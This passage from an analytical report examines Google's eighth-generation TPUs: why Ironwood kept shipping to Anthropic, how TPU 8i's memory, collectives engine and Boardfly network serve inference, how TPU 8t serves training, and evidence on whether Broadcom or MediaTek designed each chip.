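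Patel and colleagues attribute Anthropic's interest mainly to cost. They estimate that an Ironwood costs an outside customer up to 30% less per hour than a GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, while its peak speed and memory bandwidth are only about 10% lower. A customer's actual saving depends on its software. Nvidia's tools are easier to use, and Google had kept some of its best TPU tools to itself. Anthropic has former Google compiler engineers who can write their own low-level code, so a smaller buyer may not get the same results.

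Broadcom said in December that selling racks would lower its gross margin but increase its total operating profit, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

Broadcom's plan to speed up Ironwood deliveries to Anthropic in its fourth quarter matches the delivery date of the second order, but the order's full $11 billion is unlikely to fall in that quarter. That would be half of Broadcom's forecast AI revenue, leaving only the other half for networking equipment and for Google, OpenAI and Meta. Some of the racks were probably due in November and December, after the quarter ended.

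### Why Ironwood keeps shipping alongside its successor

Ironwood had been generally available for only between five weeks and four months when Broadcom began shipping TPU 8i, but buyers have a good reason to switch quickly. Vahdat calls electric power a binding constraint on data centres and says the new generation has up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. A company with a fixed supply of electricity could therefore do much more computing with TPU 8i.

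Tan did not explain the overlap in the prepared remarks on the September call. The best-documented cause is that Anthropic had already placed its orders. It committed to the second order in 2025, months before Google announced TPU 8i, and Tan scheduled Ironwood for 2026 and the new chip for 2027. No source reports that Anthropic tried to exchange one chip for the other.

Data centres are a second likely cause. TPU 8i uses a different network layout from Ironwood's torus, a different host processor and a newer generation of liquid cooling. A site with Ironwood's racks, cables and optical switches on order could not simply take TPU 8i racks instead, though this is an inference from the differences Google has published. A late change of chip would also affect other companies involved in Anthropic's sites. Patel and colleagues identify TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, two cryptocurrency miners with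 existing power connections, as suppliers of data-centre space for the first 400,000 chips. Waiting for a better chip would leave that space empty and earning no revenue.

Software probably matters less. Jajoo and colleagues tuned their programs closely to Ironwood. In one test, they divided a model to match the two chiplets and gained 4%. In another, they replaced the standard routine for attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another, with one adjusted to the chip's SRAM, which cut the time per step by 12%. Customers would need to repeat some of this work on TPU 8i, which has no SparseCores. But Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) state in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that code written for Ironwood also runs on the new generation. A customer could therefore move to TPU 8i before tuning its code, though the code would run somewhat slower until then.

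Mature software helps Ironwood stay competitive with other companies' chips. In a 2026 SemiAnalysis benchmark, Ironwood processed a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for about $0.18 at 100 tokens per second per user. The same work cost $0.22 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.28 on its B300. These chips are the relevant alternatives for buyers who can't yet get TPU 8i.

The other main cause is probably early supply of TPU 8i, since Broadcom's planned autumn ramp was for Google. Tan also said that demand exceeded the supply Broadcom had secured for 2027, and StatementDog lists advanced wafers, substrates and HBM among possible bottlenecks. This suggests that Broadcom could not have filled Anthropic's 2026 orders with the new chip while also supplying Google, even if Anthropic had asked. It does not establish a shortage of TPU 8i in particular.

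## How TPU 8i is built for inference

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the chip must finish one before starting the next. For every token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again, along with a record of the conversation so far. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic. TPU 8i has more memory than Ironwood and reads it somewhat faster, but its larger changes address delays in running one model across many chips.

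### How memory limits speed

Engineers call the record of the conversation the KV cache, after the keys and values in it. For each token, every attention layer computes a key and a value, each a list of numbers. When the model writes a later token, it uses the key to calculate how relevant the earlier token is and takes information from the value. Storing these lists avoids recomputing them at every step, but the cache grows with the text. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each stores a 1,024-number key and a 1,024-number value per token, at one byte per number. One token then takes up 80 × 2 × 1,024 = 163,840 bytes, and a conversation of 6,000 tokens about 1 gigabyte.

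Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. These are the active weights. For a single request, the chip has to read the active weights and the cache once per token, which puts an upper limit on its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active weights + KV cache)

At the start of a conversation, when the cache is negligible, a model with 50 gigabytes of active weights can generate at most 148 tokens per second on Ironwood, which reads 7,380 gigabytes per second (7,380 ÷ 50 = 148). TPU 8i reads 8,601 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to 172. The 17% increase is the same for a model of any size. Real speeds are lower because no chip keeps its memory busy all the time.

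Operators run many requests together in a batch to keep the multipliers busier. Each step reads the weights once for all users, but each user has a separate cache. The limits below assume 1 gigabyte of cache per user.

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Ironwood, tokens per second per user (total) | TPU 8i, tokens per second per user (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 GB | 145 (145) | 169 (169) |
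| 50 | 100 GB | 74 (3,690) | 86 (4,300) |
| 142 | 192 GB | 38 (5,460) | 45 (6,360) |
| 238 | 288 GB | does not fit | 30 (7,110) |

On TPU 8i, total output rises about 42-fold from the first row to the last, while each user's speed falls by more than 80%. The operator has to choose a balance between total output and speed per user. Ironwood runs out of memory at 142 users, while TPU 8i has room for 238.

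The table assumes that all users need the same 50 gigabytes of weights. That is not true of mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Different users' tokens need different experts, so a larger batch has to read more of the model. Batching still helps, but less than the table shows, until the batch is large enough to use nearly every expert.

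Operators can also raise the limit by reading fewer bytes or generating more tokens per read. If the 50 gigabytes of weights are in FP8, converting them to FP4 reduces them to 25 gigabytes and doubles TPU 8i's single-request limit to 344 tokens per second. Ironwood may share much of this gain. It has no FP4 multipliers, but xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* notes that Ironwood runs FP4 operations at the same rate as FP8.

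Speculative decoding produces more tokens each time the chip reads the model's weights. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan explain in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) that the check takes little longer than writing one token, because the chip reads the same weights either way. The large model discards any wrong guess, so the quality of the answer doesn't suffer. If each pass yields three tokens on average, TPU 8i's limit for the 50-gigabyte model rises from 172 to 516 tokens per second, before accounting for the time the small model takes.

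### What changed from Ironwood

Like Ironwood, TPU 8i has two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* also lists a separate chiplet for input and output. Each compute die has one main core, which has four of the memory stacks to itself.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8i | What it does for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 192 GiB | 288 GB | Holds larger models or more users' caches |
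| HBM bandwidth | 7,380 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | Raises the limit on tokens per second |
| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB | Keeps more of the KV cache next to the multipliers |
| Peak arithmetic | 4.6 petaFLOPS (FP8) | 10.1 petaFLOPS (FP4) | Speeds up long prompts and very large batches |
| Bandwidth to other chips, both directions | 1,200 GB/s | 2,400 GB/s | Speeds up large transfers between chips |
| Host processors | One x86 host per four TPUs | One Arm-based Axion per two TPUs | Prepares requests without holding up the TPU |
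| Engine for exchanges between chips | Four SparseCores | One Collectives Acceleration Engine | Shortens the wait at each layer |
| Network | 3D torus, up to 9,216 chips | Boardfly, up to 1,152 chips | Shortens the longest routes |

The two capacity figures are in different units, but memory chips come in binary sizes, so Google's "288 GB" probably means gibibytes too, which would make the increase exactly 50%. Capacity has grown much more than bandwidth, so the change helps an operator serving many users more than a single user who wants a fast answer.

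Google's engineers stressed at the 2026 Hot Chips processor conference that inference needs more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) per unit of arithmetic than training, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). TPU 8i has about 64% more memory bandwidth per FP4 operation than the training chip, TPU 8t.

#### Arithmetic

TPU 8i's peak arithmetic speed is hard to compare with Ironwood's. Gupta and Mugazambi give it as 10.1 petaFLOPS in FP4, a little over twice Ironwood's FP8 rate. Many AI chips run FP8 at half their FP4 speed. If TPU 8i does the same, its FP8 rate is about 5 petaFLOPS, only 9% above Ironwood's. However, heise online reports 11.6 exaFLOPS in FP8 for a pod of 1,152 chips, which also works out to 10.1 petaFLOPS per chip. Either the chip runs both formats at the same speed, or one of the labels is wrong. xpu.pub inferred an FP8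 rate of about 10 petaFLOPS from the pod figure, but did not draw conclusions without the FP4 rate.

TPU 8i's FP8 rate matters most for long prompts. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so it reads the weights once for thousands of tokens, and arithmetic limits its speed. For a model with 50 billion active weights, the matrix multiplications for an 8,000-token prompt take 2 × 50 billion × 8,000 = 800 trillion operations. In FP8, these would take at least 0.17 seconds on Ironwood, and on TPU 8i 0.16 seconds if its FP8 rate is 5 petaFLOPS or 0.08 seconds if it is 10.

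Operators can process prompts on one group of chips and generate the answers on another, and tune each group for its task. Ibarra and colleagues report that Google has long done this for its Gemini models, but did not start work on a version for outside customers until mid-2026.

FP4 can also make answers worse. Ibarra and colleagues say models lose some quality in FP4 on Nvidia's chips, but Gupta and Mugazambi, writing about TPU 8t, say large models keep their accuracy. An operator would have to test each model and use FP8 for any that fail, and TPU 8i's gain in arithmetic is uncertain in FP8.

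#### On-chip memory

On-chip SRAM grew the most, to three times Ironwood's amount. Vahdat says Google sized it for the KV cache of reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* puts SRAM's bandwidth at roughly ten times that of HBM.

Vahdat also claims that TPU 8i keeps a model's active working set entirely on the chip. A single chip can't do this for a large model, because its 384 megabytes would hold less than 1% of the 50 gigabytes of weights, or about 2,300 tokens of the example cache.

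The claim makes more sense for a model whose cache is spread over many chips. At 163,840 bytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens has a cache of 16.4 gigabytes. Spread evenly over 64 chips, the cache takes up 256 megabytes on each, which fits in TPU 8i's SRAM but not in Ironwood's. Each chip also has to read its 0.78-gigabyte share of the weights from HBM, which takes 91 microseconds per token. Reading the cache would add 30 microseconds from HBM but only about 3 from SRAM, so using SRAM cuts the total from 121 to 94 microseconds, or by 22%. With several such conversations at once, most of the cache would have to be in HBM.

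SRAM also serves as a buffer. While the cores work on one block of data, the chip fetches the next from HBM, and both have to fit in SRAM. Ibarra and colleagues describe a case in which Ironwood's software used such large blocks that little room remained for fetching ahead. Using smaller blocks raised the output of a very small model by 49%. TPU 8i has three times the space, so programmers should run into this problem less often.

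#### Host processors

Each server also has ordinary processors, called hosts, which split text into tokens, group requests into batches and send them to the TPUs. This work grows with the number of requests rather than the size of the model, so many small requests can overload the host and leave the TPUs idle. Google has therefore halved the number of TPUs per host. The new host, Axion, is an Arm processor that Google designed. Earlier TPUs used x86 hosts, the type of processor that Intel and AMD make.

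### The Collectives Acceleration Engine

The largest models don't fit on one chip, since a trillion weights exceed TPU 8i's memory even in FP4. Splitting a model across chips also makes it faster, because the chips all read their shares of the weights at the same time. Eight TPU 8i chips could read 50 gigabytes in 0.73 milliseconds, which raises the limit to about 1,380 tokens per second. But the chips must exchange results many times for every token, which can take longer than reading the weights.

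A collective operation is a data exchange among all the chips in a group. Suppose four chips each hold a quarter of a matrix and compute 3, 5, 2 and 7 as their parts of one sum. All four need the total, 17, before they can start on the next layer. An all-reduce adds the parts and gives every chip the result. In an all-gather, each chip sends its piece to all the others, and the pieces are not summed. In an all-to-all, each chip sends a different piece to each of the others.

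In training, these exchanges carry a lot of data, and the chips can often do other computation while the data moves. When a model generates an answer, the messages are small and the next layer can't start until they arrive. At TPU 8i's full link speed, sending 100 kilobytes takes less than 0.1 microseconds. Most of the delay comes from starting the operation, moving data across the chip and waiting for the last participant, so doubling the link bandwidth does little to speed up small messages.

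Ibarra and colleagues give an example from running DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, on TPUs. Google's engineers combined two all-gathers into one, which saved about 80 microseconds per layer. Across the 58 layers that need this exchange, that saved about 4.64 milliseconds per pass through the model. Eight TPU 8i chips could read 50 gigabytes of weights in less than a sixth of that time.

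Ironwood's SparseCores can run collectives while the main cores multiply, but handing over the task takes time, which can make small collectives slower. For one model, Google's engineers added a size threshold to the software so that small collectives stay on the main cores.

The Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE) is a circuit built only for this task, and it replaces all four SparseCores. It sits in the input/output chiplet, next to the network links. ServeTheHome explains that the CAE can process data there instead of sending it to a compute die, which also avoids reading and writing HBM.

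Google says the CAE cuts the on-chip latency of collectives fivefold, or "up to" fivefold in Vahdat's version. That covers only the time an operation spends inside the chip, not the time it takes to travel between chips, so the chip won't generate five times as many tokens per second. Suppose a collective takes 10 microseconds, half of it inside the chips and half on the network. The CAE would cut the on-chip time from 5 microseconds to 1 and the total from 10 to 6, a 40% reduction. If collectives made up half the time per token, each token would arrive 20% sooner. xpu.pub pointed out after the announcement in April that Google had given no figure for the overall gain, and ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk doesn't include one either.

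Removing the SparseCores also has a drawback. In mixture-of-experts models on Ironwood, they sort tokens by expert and gather them into groups, which leaves the main cores free to multiply. Gupta and Mugazambi describe the CAE as an engine for combining results and synchronising cores, so the main cores probably do the sorting on TPU 8i. TPU 8t still has SparseCores, so it is better suited to recommendation systems.

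### The Boardfly network

The CAE speeds up the part of an exchange that takes place inside the chip. Google replaced Ironwood's torus with a network called Boardfly to shorten the part between chips. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* traces the idea to Dragonfly, a 2008 design by Kim and Dally. A Dragonfly network joins machines into small, tightly connected groups and links the groups directly to one another.

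Boardfly has three levels:

1. A board holds four chips and has 16 connections to the outside.
2. Eight boards form a group of 32 chips. Copper cables join each board to the seven others and use 11 of its 16 connections, so some pairs of boards have more than one cable.
3. Optical switches join 36 groups into a pod. Each board has five connections left, which makes 40 per group. A group needs only 35 to have a direct link to every other group.

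A full pod therefore has 36 × 32 = 1,152 chips, of which Gupta and Mugazambi count up to 1,024 as active. The other 128, one-ninth of the total, are probably spares. Jouppi and colleagues explain that an Ironwood pod can run four jobs of 32 racks each and still have 16 of its 144 racks, also one-ninth, left to replace failed ones.

Boardfly pods have an eighth as many chips as the largest Ironwood pods, but xpu.pub describes the inference pod as 4.5 times larger than before. That figure matches a comparison with the smaller, 256-chip Ironwood configuration that Google also offers.

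#### Sixteen hops and seven

A hop is one step along a link from one chip to another. On a ring of eight chips, the farthest chip is four hops away, because data can travel in either direction. On a ring of 16, it is eight hops away. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, data may have to go halfway round a ring on each of the three axes:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

The average distance between two chips in this torus is half as long, at eight hops.

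In Boardfly, the longest route has seven hops:

1. to the chip on the same board that has the right copper cable
2. to the board that has the optical link to the destination group
3. to the chip on that board that has the link
4. across the optical link
5. to the chip on the arrival board that has the right copper cable
6. to the destination board
7. to the destination chip

Boardfly's longest route is therefore shorter than the average route in the torus.

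This count assumes that all four chips on a board are directly linked to one another. Gupta and Mugazambi's diagram caption describes such links, but their text calls the board a ring, in which opposite chips would be two hops apart. If it is a ring, Google would have to place the cables carefully to keep every route within seven hops.

#### Why mixture-of-experts models benefit

Mixture-of-experts models need short routes because nobody can predict which chips will have to communicate. Qwen3.5, the model in Ibarra and colleagues' benchmark, has 512 experts, which an operator spreads over many chips. The router picks experts for each token only as the model runs, so any chip may have to send data to any other and wait for the result. The layer isn't finished until the last result is back, so one long route can delay the whole group of chips.

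With 58 such layers and two trips per layer, cutting the longest route by nine hops could save up to 58 × 2 × 9 = 1,044 sequential hops per token. If each hop took half a microsecond, an illustrative value, the saving would be about half a millisecond. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to 50% better latency for communication-heavy workloads.

A larger pod also leaves room for several copies of each expert. StorageReview notes that this evens out the load when many users' tokens need the same expert at once.

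The number of hops is only a rough guide to the delay, which also depends on how long each hop takes. Ibarra and colleagues say that in their unpublished tests, a TPU torus often delivered small messages faster than Nvidia's switched network, in which every chip is one hop from every other. Google has not published the time per hop for Boardfly.

In training, much of the traffic passes between neighbouring chips in a ring, which a torus handles well. Boardfly provides less bandwidth than a torus for this traffic, so TPU 8t still uses a torus. According to ServeTheHome, TPU 8i can also use other network layouts, so some installations may not use Boardfly.

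### Google's efficiency claims

Google claims that TPU 8i delivers 80% better performance per dollar than Ironwood, but its pages state different conditions for the figure. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) applies it to inference in general. Gupta and Mugazambi write "up to" 80%, particularly for large mixture-of-experts models at low-latency targets, and Google Cloud's product page gives a similar condition. The narrower claim is more credible because the chip's main changes all help such models answer quickly. An 80% gain would cut the cost per token by 44%.

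Faster answers cost much more to generate. Ibarra and colleagues' results imply that a million tokens on Ironwood cost less than $0.04 at a target speed of 20 tokens per second per user, and $0.18 at 100.

The memory limit helps explain why a small improvement in hardware can have a large effect at high speeds. Suppose every user of the 50-gigabyte model must get at least 100 tokens per second. In the hundredth of a second available for each token, Ironwood can read 73.8 gigabytes and TPU 8i can read 86. After reading the weights, Ironwood has time to read 23.8 gigabytes of cache and TPU 8i has time to read 36. At 1 gigabyte of cache per user, Ironwood can serve 23 users and TPU 8i can serve 36, which is over 50% more, even though TPU 8i reads memory only 17% faster.

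In the same example, the gain is about 80% at a target of 117 tokens per second, but only about 23% at 40. The calculation leaves out the CAE, the network and the price of the chip, so it can't confirm Google's figure. It shows that 80% is plausible at some speeds and that the gain should be much smaller for a service with slower answers. Google has not published the model or the target speed behind its figure, or explained whether the dollars are a customer's price or its own costs.

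Google also claims that both eighth-generation chips have up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. It does not name the workload or number format it used, so an operator can expect such a gain only on work that resembles Google's test.

### Power, price and manufacturing process

Google has not published TPU 8i's power consumption or price. In mid-November 2026, its product page linked to prices for Ironwood but not for TPU 8i.

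Google's claim that TPU 8i delivers twice Ironwood's performance per watt gives only a rough idea of the chip's power draw. TPU 8i's peak FP4 performance is 2.2 times Ironwood's peak FP8 performance. If Google based its claim on these peaks, TPU 8i would draw about 10% more power than Ironwood, or roughly 1,200 watts per chip, including its share of the pod's equipment. If Google measured real inference work instead, the power draw could be quite different.

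TPU 8i's manufacturing process is also unconfirmed. Google doesn't name it in its announcements, and press reports disagree. Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more circuits in the same area and lower energy use. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC makes both eighth-generation chips on its 3-nanometre family of processes, with availability in 2026. The Next Web reported a 2-nanometre process and a target date of late 2027.

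The Next Web's date can't be right, because Broadcom had begun production shipments by 2 August 2026. TPU 8i has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, but the article gives it one die and six stacks. One die and six stacks would fit TPU 8t, so the article seems to have mixed up the two designs.

TPU 8i is more likely to use a 3-nanometre process than a 2-nanometre one, because Tom's Hardware reports 3 nanometres without hedging and gives a date that fits the shipments. Google has not confirmed this report, and the article mixes up the two chips' design partners. The shipping date alone doesn't rule out 2 nanometres, since heise online and SamMobile (2026) both combine that process with a 2026 date. However, heise online adds the word "apparently", and SamMobile mentions the process only in a list of TPU generations.

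## TPU 8t, and which company designed which chip

TPU 8t is Google's eighth-generation chip for training large models. It has less memory than TPU 8i but does more arithmetic, and its pods are much larger. Evidence since April 2026 strongly suggests that MediaTek designed TPU 8t and Broadcom designed TPU 8i, although most press reports that month said the reverse.

### The training chip

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
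|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 192 GiB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7,380 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak arithmetic | 4.6 petaFLOPS (FP8) | 12.6 petaFLOPS (FP4) | 10.1 petaFLOPS (FP4) |
| Largest pod | 9,216 chips | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips |
| Network | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |

TPU 8t reads its memory 12% more slowly than Ironwood. That matters less in training than in inference, because training usually applies each weight to thousands of tokens at once. At its peak speed, TPU 8t performs about 1,930 FP4 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A byte holds two FP4 weights, and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or four operations per byte for each token. The chip therefore needs only about 480 tokens at a time to keep its multipliers busy.

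A full TPU 8t pod has two petabytes of HBM and 9,600 chips, each with a peak speed of 12.6 petaFLOPS, for a total of 121 exaFLOPS. Google describes this as nearly three times the computing power of an Ironwood pod, but it is comparing TPU 8t's FP4 speed with Ironwood's FP8 speed. According to StorageReview, switching from 8 to 4 bits doubles the throughput of the same multipliers, so each TPU 8t chip's FP8 peak is probably about 6.3 petaFLOPS. A pod would then reach about 60 exaFLOPS in FP8, 1.4 times Ironwood's 42.5.

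Gupta and Mugazambi claim that TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar in large-scale training. Dividing 12.6 by 4.6 also gives 2.7, so the claim may assume that all the work runs in FP4 on chips that cost the same. Real training can't run entirely in FP4. For example, programs keep a 32-bit copy of the weights because a 4-bit number is too coarse to record the small correction made after each batch.

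For models that need more than one pod, Google built a network called Virgo, which can connect more than 134,000 chips, or about 14 full pods. Earlier generations used Google's general data-centre network for this. Virgo carries 47 petabits per second, or about 44 gigabytes per second for each chip. The links inside a pod carry 2,400 gigabytes per second for each chip, so the software has to keep most of the traffic within pods.

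With so many chips, some will fail during any long training run, so programs regularly save checkpoints from which they can resume. Earlier TPUs sent this data to storage through the host processor, but TPU 8t can send it directly from HBM. StorageReview puts the combined speed at 10 terabytes per second, ten times as fast as on Ironwood. At that speed, a 200-terabyte checkpoint would take 20 seconds instead of more than three minutes.

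The chip also tests itself for faults when idle, according to ServeTheHome. Google aims for 97% of a pod's potential throughput to go into useful work. If the 93% that Google reported for Gemini 2.5 measures the same thing, a 100-day run would lose three days at the target rate instead of seven.

### Why Google split the generation

Gupta and Mugazambi attribute the split to the diverging hardware needs of training and serving users. A chip that did both jobs equally well would need TPU 8t's SparseCores as well as TPU 8i's large SRAM and its engine for exchanges between chips, and each job would leave some of those circuits unused. Google's engineers argued at Hot Chips that unused circuits still take up space on the chip and part of its power budget. The two jobs also need different networks, since a torus suits training and Boardfly suits serving mixture-of-experts models.

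The division is not strict, since Vahdat notes that both chips can run various workloads. It is also not entirely new. Google made a "lite" version of TPU v4 for inference and offered the v5p and v5e side by side, although The Next Web reported that every earlier generation had been a single chip for both purposes. ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk says Google roughly alternated between inference and training designs over the years, with both now arriving in the same year. Two chips also meant two development projects, which made it easier to give one to a new partner.

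### Sunfish and Zebrafish

The confusion over the partners comes from two code names. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues called the next TPUs TPUv8AX and TPUv8X, "aka Sunfish/Zebrafish". Google did not announce the names TPU 8t and TPU 8i until April 2026, so reporters had to work out which code name belonged to which chip.

Shortly before the announcement, Mujtaba's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* attributed the training chip TPU 8t, code-named Sunfish, to Broadcom and the inference chip TPU 8i, code-named Zebrafish, to MediaTek, citing the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. The Next Web reported the same, and StorageReview used the same code names. heise online was more careful, writing that MediaTek was "reportedly" taking the lead on TPU 8i, as was Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, which used the word "understood". These articles may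 all rely on the same few reports from Taiwan, so their number adds little weight.

On 29 April, a week after Google's announcement, Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) gave the opposite answer, identifying TPU 8t as Zebrafish and MediaTek as Google's partner for it. Tan also attributed TPU 8t to MediaTek in September. Constellation Research quotes him as saying that Broadcom was shipping TPU 8i "ahead of the MediaTek version v8t, which, in fact, was initiated earlier".

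Gupta and Mugazambi name no design partner for either chip in Google's published descriptions, and ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk mentions none. But Google has published enough about the hardware to test the two versions of who designed which chip.

### Matching the code names to the chips

The Next Web described Sunfish as having two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM, and Zebrafish as having one compute die and six stacks. It gave no source for these details, and they do not match the chips it assigned them to.

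Each of Ironwood's eight stacks has eight layers of memory, and together they hold 192 gigabytes, or 3 gigabytes per layer. The new chips use stacks of 12 layers, which at the same density hold 36 gigabytes each:

8 × 36 = 288 GB

6 × 36 = 216 GB

Google lists 288 gigabytes of memory for TPU 8i and 216 for TPU 8t, so Sunfish matches TPU 8i and Zebrafish matches TPU 8t. If the April reports were right, TPU 8i would need six 48-gigabyte stacks and TPU 8t eight 27-gigabyte stacks, even though both chips use the same type of memory. A 27-gigabyte stack would also require nine layers.

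Memory speed provides a second check on the stack counts. With eight stacks, TPU 8i reads 1,075 gigabytes per second from each, and with six stacks, TPU 8t reads 1,088. These speeds are almost the same, as expected for chips that use the same type of memory. If the stack counts were reversed, the speeds would be 1,434 for TPU 8i and 816 for TPU 8t.

| | Sunfish, according to The Next Web | TPU 8i | Zebrafish, according to The Next Web | TPU 8t |
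|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory | 288 GB, if each stack holds 36 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB, if each stack holds 36 GB | 216 GB |

The number of compute dies is consistent with this. TPU 8i has two, while StorageReview describes TPU 8t as having a single main core, and heise online counts one compute die in Google's photographs and diagrams of TPU 8t.

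At Hot Chips in August, Google's engineers showed the audience two unlabelled chips, one with six stacks and a larger one with eight, and asked which was for inference. Most people correctly chose the larger one. This confirms the stack counts for both chips, regardless of where The Next Web got its information. heise online had given TPU 8t only four stacks, but each would then have to hold 54 gigabytes.

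The mistake is easy to make because training has a reputation as the more demanding job, so the chip with two compute dies looks like the training chip. SemiAnalysis called this a common misconception in a post that PulseAugur's *SemiAnalysis clarifies TPU v8i's role, emphasizing memory bandwidth over die count* reproduces. An inference chip is distinguished by how much memory it has relative to its computing power. Some articles included details that contradicted their own labels. StorageReview, for example, called TPU 8i Zebrafish but gave it eight memory stacks.

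Google is also unlikely to have planned Sunfish for training and later switched it to inference. TPU 8i's large SRAM and its engine for exchanges between chips are built into the silicon, so Google had to plan them for inference early in the chip's development.

The hardware links the code names to the chips, but linking the code names to the companies requires other evidence. The April reports and Counterpoint Research both attribute Zebrafish to MediaTek. If Zebrafish is TPU 8t, MediaTek is the partner for the training chip, as Tan said. Broadcom's shipments of TPU 8i support this independently. Tan would know which chip Broadcom was delivering to Google, and a false statement to investors about it would be easy to expose.

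### Why Google wanted a second partner

MediaTek has a smaller role in TPU 8t than Broadcom usually has in a TPU. In March 2025 the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba relayed a report that Google would do most of the design itself. MediaTek would handle the input/output module, which connects the main processor to other components, as well as quality control and the orders to TSMC. A year later, Counterpoint Research similarly described Google as designing the compute die and MediaTek the input/output die. Calling TPU 8t "MediaTek's chip" is therefore shorthand, since Google designed its most important part.

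Under the new arrangement, Google also buys the memory for TPU 8t directly. Under what Counterpoint Research calls the turnkey model, Broadcom buys the HBM and adds 15% to 20% to its price. At Epoch AI's estimate of $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the chip's 216 gigabytes cost about $2,200 to $4,300, so Google would avoid a markup of roughly $320 to $860 per chip. Counterpoint Research expects MediaTek's TPU shipments to approach 5 million in 2028. At that volume, Google would save about $1.5 billion a year even at the low end of that range, provided that it can buy memory as cheaply as Broadcom does.

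The reported markup fits Thuener's explanation for the expected fall in Broadcom's gross margin. If Broadcom buys memory for $100 and sells it for $115 to $120, its margin on that memory is 13% to 17%, far below the roughly 60% that Epoch AI assumes for an entire TPU.

An analyst newsletter's price estimate for the MediaTek chip also suggests that Google supplies the memory. FUNDA (2026), in *Deep|AI Infra 2026*, estimated a price of $4,500 and a gross margin of 40%, which leaves $2,700 for the cost of making the chip. If that also had to cover the HBM, at most about $500 would remain for the silicon, packaging and testing. The price is therefore not comparable with Epoch AI's $12,000 estimate for an Ironwood, which includes memory.

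The Next Web put the saving from Zebrafish at 20% to 30% compared with Sunfish. Much of that may come from the hardware, since Zebrafish has one fewer compute die and two fewer memory stacks. But Laoyaoba cited people at TSMC and Broadcom who said MediaTek charges Google less per chip.

The Next Web and heise online both pointed out that a second partner gives Google more bargaining power. This helps mainly with future generations, because Google can offer the next project to whichever company asks for less. It can't move its TPU 8i orders to MediaTek if Broadcom raises the price, since a new design would take years.

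The effect on supply is less certain. Both companies depend on TSMC, whose packaging capacity limits how many AI chips anyone can make. A new partner may win Google a larger share of that capacity, but it doesn't increase the total. Laoyaoba's report listed MediaTek's close relationship with TSMC among Google's reasons for working with the company, and The Next Web reported that MediaTek had asked TSMC for seven times as much packaging capacity. FUNDA estimated in April that Google would want 12 million TPUs in 2027 but receive closer to 7 million.

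### MediaTek's schedule and revenue

MediaTek does not name Google, but refers to its "first AI accelerator ASIC project for a US hyperscale customer". An ASIC is a chip designed for one use, and a hyperscale customer is a company with very large data centres. The project's schedule matches what Counterpoint Research and FUNDA expected for Zebrafish.

On its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, MediaTek forecast more than $1 billion from data-centre chips in all of 2026. One quarter later, it forecast about $2 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026 alone and said that production was on schedule. Taipei Times (2026) reported on 1 August that, on the next call, chief executive Rick Tsai still expected volume production in the fourth quarter.

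On 30 October, Tsai announced that shipments had begun in September and would bring in $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’* (2026). He forecast about $16 billion from the project in 2027, or roughly 20% of the market for such chips, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026). TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026) also gives $16 billion. In the spring, MediaTek had been aiming for 10% to 15% of an $80 billion market, or $8 billion to $12 billion.

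Counterpoint Research and FUNDA both estimated that MediaTek would ship about 400,000 chips in 2026. At FUNDA's price of $4,500 per chip, that would bring in $1.8 billion, close to MediaTek's forecast in the spring. The later forecast of $2.5 billion would equal the revenue from about 555,000 chips at $4,500 or 400,000 at $6,250. MediaTek has not said whether it expects to sell more chips or charge more for them, and the revenue could also include payments for development work.

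Reuters' summary of the October call contains no reply to Tan from MediaTek. The company did respond to rumours of a delay to its second AI chip. *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that it still expects mass production of that chip in the first quarter of 2028.

### Broadcom's head start

Broadcom began shipping TPU 8i between 4 May and 2 August, and MediaTek's first shipments followed in September, one to five months later. Tan presented Broadcom's lead as a sign of how hard these chips are to develop, implying that Broadcom is better at developing them than a competitor that had started earlier.

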